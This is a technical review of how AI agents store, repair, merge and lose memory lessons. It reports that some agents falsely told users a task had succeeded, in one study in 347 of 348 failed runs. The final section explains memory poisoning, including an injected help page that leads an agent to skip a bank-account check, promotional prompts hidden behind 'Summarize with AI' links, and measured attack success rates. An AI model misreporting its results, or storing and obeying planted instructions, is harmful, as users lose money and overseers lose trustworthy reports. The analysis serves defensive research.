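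The memory took several forms. A full history contained the actions, results and feedback, while a skill contained only general procedures and checks. A hybrid added some of the details back to the skill. The table gives the number of targets passed out of 100, first with the failed version and then with the repaired one.

| Memory | ThinkingBox | APEX with files | APEX with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
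| None | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Full history | 23 → 67 | 42 → 41 | 45 → 45 |
| Skill | 35 → 64 | 39 → 42 | 44 → 45 |
| Hybrid | 28 → 60 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 40 |

In ThinkingBox, every form of the repaired version beat both the failed version and no memory. In APEX, chance could explain every difference between the repaired and failed versions, but the memory still had an effect. With full histories and text only, the repair turned ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, so total successes stayed at 45.

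Part of the large ThinkingBox gain only restored successes that the agent could achieve with no memory. With full histories, the repair turned 46 failures into successes and two successes into failures. On 22 of those 46 targets, the agent had succeeded with no memory but failed with the failed version. On the other 24, it had failed in both conditions.

Zhang and Lin analysed the results retrospectively, without registering their hypotheses in advance. The ThinkingBox targets belong to only 15 families of similar tasks, so they provide less evidence than 100 unrelated tasks would. All the ThinkingBox gains over the failed version and over no memory remained significant after correction for 24 comparisons when Zhang and Lin treated each target as independent, but none did when they treated each family as a unit. They also ran each condition only once per target, so some of the 22 restored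 successes may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The simulated user had access to the reason the hidden check had failed, which probably made its feedback better than most real corrections.

### The two references an update needs

Let P(new) be the success rate with the repaired memory, P(old) the rate with the previous version, and P(none) the rate of the no-memory baseline. The gain from the repair then splits into two parts:

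P(new) − P(old) = [P(new) − P(none)] + [P(none) − P(old)]

The gain from repairing a memory is the benefit of the new memory over a fresh start plus the harm the old memory was doing. For full histories in ThinkingBox, the gain of 44 points consists of 25 points of benefit and 19 points of harm removed. For skills, the gain of 29 points consists of 22 and 7. The gain is 15 points larger for full histories, but 12 of those points come from the greater harm done by the failed histories. The repaired versions differ by only three points, which could be due to chance.

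An agent needs to compare a repaired memory with the previous version to decide whether to replace the old text, and with a no-memory baseline to decide whether to use either text. If the new version beats the old one but not the baseline, the agent should retire both. If the old version beats both the new one and the baseline, the agent should keep the old one, even though the repair passed its test. In text-only APEX, the hybrid memories passed 48 targets before the repair and 40 after it, compared with 47 for no memory. That drop could be chance, but an agent that looked only at the accepted repair would have no reason to check.

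Leave-one-out replay already provides one of these references, because it repeats a task without the lesson. The agent also has to save the previous wording whenever it edits a lesson. Suppose it changes lesson a to "read the day first, unless the supplier is American." It could load a sample of recent files into a test database three times, once with the old wording, once with the new wording and once without the lesson. The sample should include both American and European suppliers, because a rule that always read the month first would look perfect if every file were American.

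### A procedure that carried over and a convention that did not

Two of the cases in *After the Fix* show how one repair can contain both reusable and local knowledge. In a ThinkingBox episode, an insurance customer wanted to restore a policy cancelled eight days earlier, within the 30-day limit. In the target task, another customer asked 35 days after cancellation, so the agent had to refuse. It did so with no memory, with the failed skill and with the repaired skill. But it followed the required procedure of opening a ticket, acting and then closing the ticket only when it had the repaired skill. In the other two conditions, it created a ticket already marked as solved.

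The decision had changed between the two customers, but the procedure still applied. The same pattern appeared across the benchmark. With full histories, the number of targets with a ticket procedure violation fell from 55 to two. Of the 54 targets where the violation disappeared, 37 passed and 17 still failed for other reasons.

In the APEX case, the agent had to value a company. Analysts discount future cash because money is worth less the later it arrives. They can treat a year's cash as arriving at the end of the year (full-year discounting) or halfway through it (the mid-year convention). The new request specified the mid-year convention, but the repaired skill described full-year discounting as approved by the user. The agent calculated both versions, with 6 and 5.5 years of discounting, and chose the full-year one. Its answers were 40.45 and 44.83 instead of 41.62 and 46.22.

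In both APEX settings, the agent passed this target with no memory and with all three failed versions, but failed it with all three repaired ones. The approval was genuine, but it applied to the earlier request. Zhang and Lin chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts happen or whether the word "approved" caused this one.

A repair can also narrow a memory to the right scope. In another APEX pair, the failed hybrid led the agent to combine three product lists into 4,900 rows. With the repaired hybrid, the agent used only the 2,500-row list specified in the request and got the right answer.

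An agent may not act on a rule even when it applies. In two ThinkingBox cases, the agent left the ticket type unset even though a summary of the successful repair included an instruction to set it. The agent set it when the summary came with a log of the successful actions. Adding the log raised the number of targets passed from 56 to 67 in ThinkingBox and from 40 to 52 in text-only APEX. The APEX result is only five points above the result with no memory, so much of that gain again offsets the harm from using the summary alone.

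### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when experience from one task lowers performance on another, and it can happen even when memory helps on average. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on six benchmarks, each time giving it memories only from the other benchmarks. Without memory, the agent using GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 53.4% when the memories were complete trajectories and 56.0% when they were general insights. The larger gain was about 18 tasks out of roughly 490.

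These averages hide losses. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, trajectories lowered success from 31.5% to 27.0%, while insights raised it to 36.0%. Kim and colleagues examined tasks that the agent had solved only without memory and found three main causes of failure:

- A memory looked similar to the task but had a different underlying structure, so it gave the agent false assumptions.
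- Advice about testing gave the agent too much confidence in superficial checks, and it missed formal requirements.
- The agent applied a generally good practice where the new task required something else.

In one case, the agent had to complete a C++ program but retrieved a workflow for writing a single file in R. It followed that workflow and overwrote the existing C++ files without checking their structure. Trajectories and workflows are particularly likely to cause such errors because they contain commands that the agent can copy. Xiong and colleagues call this copying tendency "experience-following".

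General advice can also mislead. One insight was to check that all the data and pretrained models were present before starting a long experiment. The agent's new task was to improve a maze-solving program and train five versions of it. The agent cited the insight as a reason to do only a short trial run, and failed. A more general lesson doesn't necessarily hold in more situations. When Kim and colleagues compared their most general insights with their most specific ones, the general ones led by only 1.1 percentage points.

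The effect also depends on where the memory is used. According to *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), memory from other environments raised success on SWE-bench but lowered it on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. An agent that uses one memory store for several kinds of work should therefore measure the effect of its lessons on each kind separately.

### Similar tasks with opposite goals

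Some of the worst mismatches come from tasks that share almost all their words. "Heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies" have similar embeddings, but following the procedure for one defeats the purpose of the other. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system with two defences against this error.

STRATA tags each lesson with its application, operation and object. These tags account for 30% of the similarity score, so two lessons about tin score lower if one is about heating it and the other is about cooling it. STRATA also adds a contrast link between lessons whose operations are opposites. When the agent retrieves one, STRATA also shows the other, with a warning not to confuse the two.

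The table gives the scores with and without these links, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Without contrast links | With contrast links |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 78.7 | 96.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 89.5 | 98.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 43.8 | 45.6 |

The gains are largest where opposite operations are common, which supports Zhu and colleagues' explanation. But the ScienceWorld test had only 23 tasks, so the size of its gain is uncertain. Removing the tags had a wider effect, lowering the average score across all the benchmarks from 72.9 to 59.8.

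The rule for adding links depends on a hand-written list of opposites, which contains heating/cooling and creating/deleting, so it misses many conflicts. Zhu and colleagues also report that Hermes, another agent with memory, scored −100 on a group of ScienceWorld tasks about finding living things, which an agent without memory solved. Neither pair obviously covers those tasks.

For the data-import agent, the most useful lessons to pair would be "day first" and "month first." The agent could link lesson a to a lesson for American files and always retrieve the two together, along with a way to tell which applies. If the first number in a date is above 12, the day comes first, and if the second number is above 12, the month comes first. If a file contains neither kind of date, the agent needs the supplier's description of the format.

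### Lessons that become obsolete

A correct lesson can also stop applying over time. If the supplier behind lesson d stops repeating its header, a script that always deletes the middle line will delete a real row. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a tool changes and no error appears.

One experiment used a simple calendar, task list and mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar called the list of participants "attendees" and the other called it "guests." An agent completed a task on one version, then attempted a similar task on either the same version or the other one. When the version changed, the program still accepted requests in the old form but ignored or misread the changed part. In one run, the tool's current definition listed "guests," but the agent wrote "attendees" as before. The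 calendar stored a meeting without participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for example listing priorities from 1 to 4 without stating which was highest. Averaged over six models, agents succeeded on 63% of these tasks with no experience, 100% with valid experience, and 23% when a change had made their experience outdated.

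Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded on only 26% to 49% of tasks, while agents without experience succeeded on 88% to 100%, depending on the type of change. At most 6% of runs with experience searched the documentation before making a change, whether or not the experience was valid. The success rate after a change also fell as agents gained experience, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

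These were short tasks on artificial services, and Xu and colleagues deliberately chose changes that caused no errors. Real services often reject an outdated request, which gives the agent a chance to notice. But the problem also exists in real services. In the to-do app Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) similarly points out that a new release can make skills for a software package outdated without producing an error that would prompt a repair.

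Scores based on past success fall slowly after a change makes a lesson obsolete. A lesson with 80 successes and no failures needs 54 failures before its Memory Worth drops below 0.60, Simsek's boundary for a high-value lesson. This assumes that someone records the failures. With complete documentation, the agents in *Experience Rot* reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs after a change. If the agent's own report served as the verifier, such failures would count as successes for the obsolete lesson.

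### Recorded preconditions

An agent can limit a lesson by storing its conditions with it. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that contains a trigger, a procedure, the procedure's limits, a way to verify the result, and links to supporting episodes. Failed episodes help set the limits, and a user's correction can narrow them later.

For lesson a, the trigger would be an ambiguous date column, and the limit would be that the file must contain evidence that the day comes first. The links would lead to the original file, where the date 25/04/2026 showed the order. Without this record, a later reader could not tell that the agent had established the date order for only one supplier.

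It is still uncertain whether such limits help. When Tang and colleagues removed the step that filters skills for applicability, success fell by 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points in all five kinds of task, a difference of only one to three tasks in each. The filter also used estimates of a skill's value, so the test does not show the effect of the recorded limits alone. Zhang and Lin propose a cleaner experiment that would compare three versions of the same repaired skills: one unchanged, one with a general reminder to check the new task, and one that states the conditions under which each rule applied. The version with the reminder is included because any warning might make an agent more careful.

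A program can check some conditions without relying on the model's judgement. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, which searches a skill for assumptions about the outside world, such as software versions, web addresses and names of data fields. A language model decides which of these the skill depends on, so a version number counts if it is in an installation command but not if it is in a comment. SkillGuard then compares only the assumptions that count with the current state of the tools.

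Because of this distinction, SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 test cases, built from 49 skills, where nothing the skill depended on had changed. A checker that treated every mention as important had a false-positive rate of 40%. Using the best model tested, SkillGuard found 76% of the known problems. In a separate test on live conditions, 86% of its alarms were correct by a conservative count.

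Naming the broken assumption also helped with repair. A model repaired the skill in one round in 78% of cases when told which assumption had failed, compared with 10% when told only that the skill was out of date. The specific message often included the new value, so it sometimes gave the model the answer. Fan and colleagues also counted many repairs as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which doesn't prove that the skill worked.

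### Checks around each use

Recording the condition under which a lesson applies is not enough, because the model may read it and ignore it. In *Experience Rot*, adding a version number to the tools and a notice of the update raised the success rate after a change only from 46% to 50%. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool's definition but used it anyway because it had worked before. In tests of personal assistants, *STALE* (2026) likewise found that recognising an outdated memory did not ensure that the assistant acted on the new information.

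When Xu and colleagues told agents in their standing instructions to read the documentation first, success fell to 29%. When they put the same sentence at the end of the user's request, success rose to 99%. But this worked only if the documentation contained the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent read it, but only 25% of the tasks succeeded.

Inspecting the result afterwards was the more reliable remedy. Agents that had to read back what the program stored, and correct any mismatch, succeeded on 91% of tasks with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. They needed 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about three for an agent with valid experience. This remedy suits actions the agent can undo, such as loading a file, but the agent has to check its lesson before an action it can't undo, such as a payment.

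An agent can also decline to use its memory. STRATA supplies no lessons when none reaches a minimum similarity to the task. This threshold removes weak matches, but it would not stop lesson a from being used on an American file, because the lesson and the file match closely.

### Rewriting a lesson to fit the task

The agent can keep an old lesson and adapt it before each use. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied successful ALFWorld trajectories that used an older command format. An agent using a small Qwen model completed 72.4% of 134 tasks without retrieved memory, but 20.1% with the old trajectories. After a program converted the outdated commands, changing 19 of 877 lines, the success rate rose to 82.1%.

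Most of the advice in those trajectories was evidently still good. Shortening them to about an eighth of their length without converting the commands raised success only to 23.1%, so the old format caused most of the harm. Deleting the trajectories for their poor results would have lost useful experience. But the conversion was easy to specify because Li and colleagues had a fixed list of old commands and their replacements. An agent can't use such a list to decide whether a discounting convention suits a new request.

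Having a language model rewrite memories is more flexible but less predictable. Kim and colleagues had a model adapt retrieved memories to each new coding task. On three benchmarks, the agent solved 58.4% of the tasks without memory, 60.8% with the adapted memories and 63.0% with the original ones. The researchers suggest a model can't easily predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need later.

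In both experiments, the stored originals stayed intact, so a bad adaptation could affect only the current task. If the agent replaces the original with the adapted text, it may lose the conditions that made the lesson true, and every later task will start from the shortened version.

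## Consolidation: what is lost when lessons are rewritten and merged

Suppose the data-import agent merges lessons a, b and c to save space. It first writes, "If any first number in a date column exceeds 12, read the day first. This is common in invoices and in files from the branch office." At the next update it shortens this to "Invoices and branch-office files put the day first," and later to "Read dates with the day first." Each version looks like a fair summary of the one before, but an agent that follows the last one will misread American files. If the agent kept only the latest version, it has also lost the test that would have revealed the mistake.

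Agents take this risk because one short rule can replace many long episodes. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which describes a system that learns to consolidate memories between tasks, points out that a library of general procedures grows with the variety of an agent's work rather than the number of its runs.

### Agent Workflow Memory

*Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM; Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) turns successful runs on websites into workflows. Each workflow describes its goal and lists steps, each recording the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and its action. A language model writes the workflows and is instructed to pick out recurring subtasks and replace specific values with placeholders. From an order for dry cat food, it might save a procedure for finding any product, with "{product-name}" in place of "dry cat food". Later workflows can extend earlier ones. After learning to find a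 place by name on a map site, the agent added steps for getting the place's zip code.

On the 812 tasks of WebArena, an agent using GPT-4 and AWM succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no handwritten workflows. But generalising may not have caused the gain. Wang, Mao and colleagues also tested a version that kept each distinct run almost unchanged, removing only duplicates and actions that could not be executed, and it succeeded on 35.6% of tasks, though it took slightly more steps. On another benchmark, Mind2Web, the agent got 45.1% of steps correct with the general workflows and 43.4% with the nearly unchanged runs.

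### Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE

AWM adds new workflows to those it already has. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, have the model rewrite its whole memory after each question. If M is the current memory, x the question and y the model's answer, a curator (the same model with different instructions) writes the next memory:

M′ = Cur(M, x, y)

The curator never sees the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself what deserves a place.

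Rewriting lessons can work very well. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles without memory and 99% with a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet that also retrieved past answers. Early on, the model had written a program that tried every combination, and the curator saved it. When the model received similar past answers unedited, it solved only 6%.

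On 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50.0% correctly with a curated memory and 26.7% with its full history. Most of that gap seems to come from the length of the history, because the model reached 43.3%, only two questions fewer than with the curated memory, when it was given just the most similar past answers, unedited.

Suzgun and colleagues also noticed a weakness in rewriting. The model sometimes replaced the lessons to be kept with a note that the previous content was preserved, without copying them out.

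Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded an extreme case when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. After 60 updates, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update reduced the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without memory. The researchers call this context collapse and distinguish it from brevity bias, the tendency of automatic prompt-writing methods to settle on short, generic instructions that leave out useful detail.

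Their own system, ACE, avoids full rewrites. Its memory is a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. One component attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new items. An ordinary program adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates, so no model has to reproduce the old text. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, accuracy was 67.3% when ACE rewrote its memory in full and 76.2% when it made small additions, so most of the improvement over no memory depended on not rewriting old items.

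ACE still needs good feedback. When it had no correct answers to learn from, its accuracy at labelling terms in financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

### One update against many

A memory can be faulty because the agent stored bad experiences or because it rewrote good ones badly. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the first cause by giving models only useful experiences to consolidate.

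The clearest test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 selected puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from correct solutions to those puzzles and attempted the puzzles again with the lessons in its input.

The model solved 18 of the 19 puzzles when it consolidated all the solutions in one update, but only 10 (52.6%) by the tenth round when it updated its memory after every puzzle. Both memories came from the same correct solutions, so the difference must come from how the model updated them. The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the body and the figure show that it solved about that share.

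The difference was smaller over ten repetitions, in which the single update averaged 70.0% and the stream averaged 55.8%. The standard deviations were between seven and eight points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the single update was evidently less safe than the first run suggested.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles that it had solved in at least half of ten runs without memory. After one round of consolidation, its average success rate fell only slightly, from 58.5% to 55.1%, but it failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. Its average on the other 22 must have been about 83%, so the lessons probably made some puzzles easier while preventing it from solving others. After ten rounds, its overall average was 38.5%, and it failed 13 puzzles in every run.

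The same pattern appeared on WebShop, where an agent with a memory built by AWM succeeded in 64% of test episodes when the memory came from 8 examples and 20% when it came from 128. The agent also succeeded in 20% without memory, so the additional examples had cancelled the entire benefit.

The length of the memory doesn't explain the damage. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded the input with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points. Better instructions repaired only part of the damage. An automatic prompt search raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, and the best prompt it found had the model treat the stored strategies as tentative hints.

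### Agents that manage their own memory

A capable agent with full control of its memory might avoid these mistakes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four models a general coding agent's tools and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their lessons. The table shows percentage accuracy on 50 test puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
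| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The table's caption is wrong to say that every model ended at or below its level without memory, since Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above it. Measuring the decline from each model's peak overstates the loss, because the peak is the best of several measurements and will include some luck. For GPT-5.5, the peak was only one puzzle better than no memory. Compared with no memory, which is a fairer baseline, two models ended worse, one ended level and one ended better.

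Keeping lessons as separate items did not always prevent performance from falling either. In a comparison of seven memory systems, ACE had the largest drop from its peak, losing 50 percentage points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini. With Claude Sonnet 5, it lost 10 points.

### Three ways in which merging goes wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues traced the faulty lessons to three mechanisms. The first is misgrouping, in which the model combines experiences that follow different rules. Their puzzles came in six types, such as changing the largest object or changing only objects inside a frame. When the model had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it often merged lessons across types. It could tell the types apart when it had more time, but collecting examples of all six took 568 puzzles. The data-import agent would make this mistake if it merged the currency repair with the date repairs because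 both came from invoices.

Even correctly grouped lessons can lose the conditions under which they apply, as the date rule did. In ALFWorld, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean the object first. Across 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that kept consolidating everything into one store fell a total of 203 points behind an agent that used only lessons from the current task. Based on a model's labels, the shared store gained overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast and useless ones about 20 times as fast.

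The third mechanism is overfitting, which occurs when the experiences are too similar. After repeated updates on one type of puzzle, the agent still solved the exact puzzles it had seen but failed simple variations. If every file with day-first dates had come from one supplier, the data-import agent might likewise write a rule that depends on that supplier's column names.

A single bad lesson can lower an agent's success rate. In one WebShop memory, a workflow led the agent to keep opening the next page of results when it should have bought the product. Removing that workflow raised the success rate.

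### Which part of an update does the damage

Rewriting lessons after every puzzle can lose information at three points. The model may leave something out when it first turns an episode into a lesson, earlier lessons may influence how it interprets the new episode, and the model may damage an old lesson while editing it. To separate these effects, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted the updates in different ways and measured GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 steps.

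| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0 |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the correct solutions unchanged | 76.6 |

Without any memory, accuracy was 38.6%. The figures don't clearly support the paper's description of editing in place as the most damaging single step. Forbidding edits raised accuracy by about seven points, no more than the standard deviation of the first result, and hiding the old lessons added another 20 points. The model apparently carried mistakes from its old lessons into the new ones even when it couldn't edit the old text.

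Hiding old lessons can't work indefinitely, because the agent would keep storing the same ones. With larger updates, the version that hid them produced nearly five times as many entries and eventually exceeded the model's input limit. Letting the agent add and delete lessons, but not edit them, is more practical. This did 14 points better than adding alone, so deletion helped even though rewriting did not.

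When the model had to consolidate, updating less often also helped. Its accuracy was 43.2% with an update after every puzzle and 59.0% with an update after every 32. A larger batch makes it easier to see which puzzles belong together. Both figures were still well below the 76.6% for keeping the solutions.

### Retain, delete or consolidate

In another experiment, the agent had one store for episodes and another for lessons. It could choose to retain an episode, delete an item or consolidate several episodes into a lesson. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared this agent with one that had to consolidate every time and discard the episodes, and with one that could only retain or delete.

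When the agent could choose whether to consolidate, it quickly filled its episode store and wrote few lessons. It generally solved more puzzles over 400 steps than the agent that had to consolidate. Lessons alone did no better than no memory, so most of the benefit came from the episodes. An agent that could not write lessons did at least as well as the one that could choose.

According to the abstract, free choice doubled accuracy. But in a table of ten-run averages, forced consolidation beats free choice in six of nine comparisons, which cover three batch sizes at three points in the stream. The evidence is therefore stronger for keeping episodes than for letting the agent decide when to consolidate.

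Stored episodes also did well against published methods. The table gives average success on ALFWorld over four runs, in per cent.

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| All episodes | 91.1 | 81.9 |
| 16 episodes | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| ACE | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| AWM | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1 | 48.2 |

The episodes in this test were not completely raw, since a model had summarised each one, but they had not been merged with other episodes or repeatedly rewritten. They also didn't always give better results. On AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE completed 74% of the tasks, while the best selection of episodes completed 70%.

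### When rewriting is worth the risk

Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that an agent can't rely on episodes forever, because the store grows without limit and separate episodes don't show what they have in common. The program for the Game of 24 helped GPT-4o far more than any number of past answers. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) agrees with ACE's warning about excessive brevity, but adds that weak models need less memory than strong ones.

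Some rewriting helps, as it did with the short skills in *After the Fix* and with SkillBrew, which tested each edited store before adopting it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also tested lessons before storing them, and found that narrowing the scope of some harmful lessons removed the harm and kept the useful part.

Other systems limit what a rewrite may discard. The robot agent in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) can replace its entire memory after each attempt, within a 32-kilobyte limit, but the memory includes sample commands and their results as evidence. The agent is also instructed not to reuse coordinates measured in one scene in another. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), the agent retells what it did in less detail each time, but it may not shorten a fact it has already extracted. It may only merge identical facts or revise one in light of later information.

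Merging can also preserve how much evidence supports a lesson. The system in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* counts how many times the agent has independently derived a lesson and carries that count over when it merges duplicates. The data-import agent should do the same when it merges e and f.

None of this helps if the first summary was wrong and the episode is gone. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent with a stored rule that a task was complete once an object was next to a lit lamp. The run that the rule was drawn from contradicted it, and the agent failed a task that it could do without memory. The paper's system keeps every run unchanged, so an agent that doubts a rule can check it against the original run.

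### Cutting parts out of a case

Leake and Schack (2015) observe in *Flexible Feature Deletion* that most maintenance methods in case-based reasoning keep or delete whole cases, although one case may be many times larger than another and only part of it may be useful. To save space, they propose deleting features, the individual pieces of information in a case. A system can delete a feature from every case or only from selected cases. In a film database, for example, it could remove an actor from the films in which he had a minor role and keep him in the others.

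One study compared eleven deletion rules on 74,720 films and television programmes, 7,785 bills from the US Congress and 1,470 travel packages. Each rule reduced the data in stages from 90% of its original size to 10%. A problem counted as solved if another remaining case shared more than half of its features.

Leake and Schack expected deleting features to work better than deleting whole cases, but the results were mixed. For each dataset, the first rule in their list of the best ones deleted whole cases. For films, this rule deleted the largest cases first, since a long-running soap opera takes up space with hundreds of actors who appear nowhere else. Two of the best four rules for films deleted features. For bills, the worst rule was deleting random features from random cases. They suggest that a bill's sponsors are about equally informative, so a random deletion is more likely to remove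 something important.

The test measured only whether the system could find a similar case, not whether the shortened case still led to a good solution. *Feature Deletion and Case Discovery in Case-Base Maintenance* (Schack, 2023) describes a later method that takes this into account by first deleting the parts that the system could best reconstruct from its other knowledge. For example, a cooking program that knows how to add toppings to a pizza can leave them out of the stored recipe. In a path-finding test, this method preserved more competence than the original rules did.

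Compression can even increase competence. If several cases share a component, the system can store it once as a separate case and leave a marker in each original. Schack calls this creative destruction, because the system can then use the component for problems that none of the original cases would have solved.

Deleting part of an episode is safer in one respect than asking a model to rewrite it, because the remaining text is still what the agent recorded. But deleting a condition can make a lesson too general, just as a bad summary can. The data-import agent could probably write the code for day-first dates again, so it can cut that code from the episode behind lesson a. But it could not work out that the supplier's file contained the date 25/04/2026, so it should keep that line.

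## Poisoning: lessons planted by someone else

The faulty lessons so far came from the agent's own mistakes, ratings that rewarded the wrong thing, or careless rewriting, but an outsider can also plant one. Suppose a supplier's invoices fail to load because of a malformed total row, and the data-import agent looks up the supplier's help page, which a thief has altered. The page has correct instructions for removing the row, but also advice to skip the step that compares the bank account on each invoice with the one in the company's records. The agent follows both, the file loads correctly, and the agent stores them together as lesson i. The lesson works for months. Then an invoice arrives with a different bank account, the agent skips the comparison, and the company pays the thief.

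Poisoning means putting false or hostile content into a store to steer later behaviour. Lesson i would be noise if a careless employee of the supplier had written the same page, so only the intent makes it poisoning. Intent matters for maintenance because an attacker, unlike a random error, can adapt to the rule meant to catch bad lessons. The attacker can write a lesson that looks useful, agrees with neighbouring lessons and does harm only in chosen situations.

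Poisoning often begins with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads during a task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injected instruction works only while it is in the model's input, so the attacker has to deliver it every time, whereas a poisoned memory has to be written successfully only once.

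### Routes into the store

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, group attacks partly by the access that the attacker needs. There are four main routes:

- Direct writing: the attacker can edit the store or the documents behind it. This requires the most access.
- Ordinary conversation: the attacker is a normal user, and the agent stores what it concludes from their requests.
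- Content read through tools: the attacker controls a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working for someone else. Lesson i arrived this way.
- Shared stores: several people or agents use one store, so a lesson that one of them introduces can affect the others.

Except in direct writing, the agent itself usually stores the memory. Dash and colleagues list four occasions when it does this. The agent may follow an explicit request to remember something, or a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. It may summarise a long history to save space. It may also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, often after recovering from an error or receiving a user's correction, and an agent that learns from repairs does this all the time.

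### Attempts against deployed products

Companies have already tried to plant memories in commercial assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, in 60 days of AI-related links from email traffic. The prompts tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The companies had placed them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

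All 31 were real businesses, and some worked in health or finance, where biased advice can do serious harm. Free software for adding such buttons to a website was already available. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning and compares it to the tricks websites use to rise in search results.

The report documents attempts but does not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or later gave biased advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The report's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a planted recommendation is hypothetical. The planted items were preferences, which an assistant might apply to any conversation, rather than lessons from repairs.

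Dash and colleagues also list Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock among the systems with real-world incidents. Both reports come from security researchers, and finding a weakness in a product doesn't show that anyone has used it against customers. Most of the evidence on how planted content behaves after it enters a store comes from laboratory tests.

### From one planted text to later tasks

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed planted text through five memory systems. They built 155 task sequences in office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. Each task ran in a separate session, so the agent could carry information forward only through its memory or its changes to the simulated environment.

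In the basic test, they added one hostile text to one tool result in the first session and did not interfere again. They checked three stages. Writing succeeded if the store afterwards contained the text, whether word for word, reworded or in part. Retrieval succeeded if the text came back in a later session. Use succeeded if the agent then did what the attacker wanted. The table gives the results, in per cent, for 93 sequences that each stayed within one kind of work. The model was GPT-5.6-Luna, and the hostile text had not been tuned to any memory system.

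| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs with a later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 46 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 25 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 17 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 15 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 39 |

Four of the systems almost always stored the planted text, so the storage step did little to stop the attack. Mem0 did better, possibly because it has a language model extract facts from each session, which may drop some of the planted content. The systems differed more in what they retrieved. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, which tend to include the planted text. Graphiti also stores the full episode, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, those facts left out the planted text even though the stored episode contained it word for word.

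When the agent retrieved the planted text, it acted on it in only about a quarter of tasks in four systems, and in about a seventh in Mem0. The attacker in these tests had not tailored the text to the memory system. When Yang and colleagues used texts adapted to each system, the share of runs with an affected task rose to between 30% and 71%.

### Persistence and propagation

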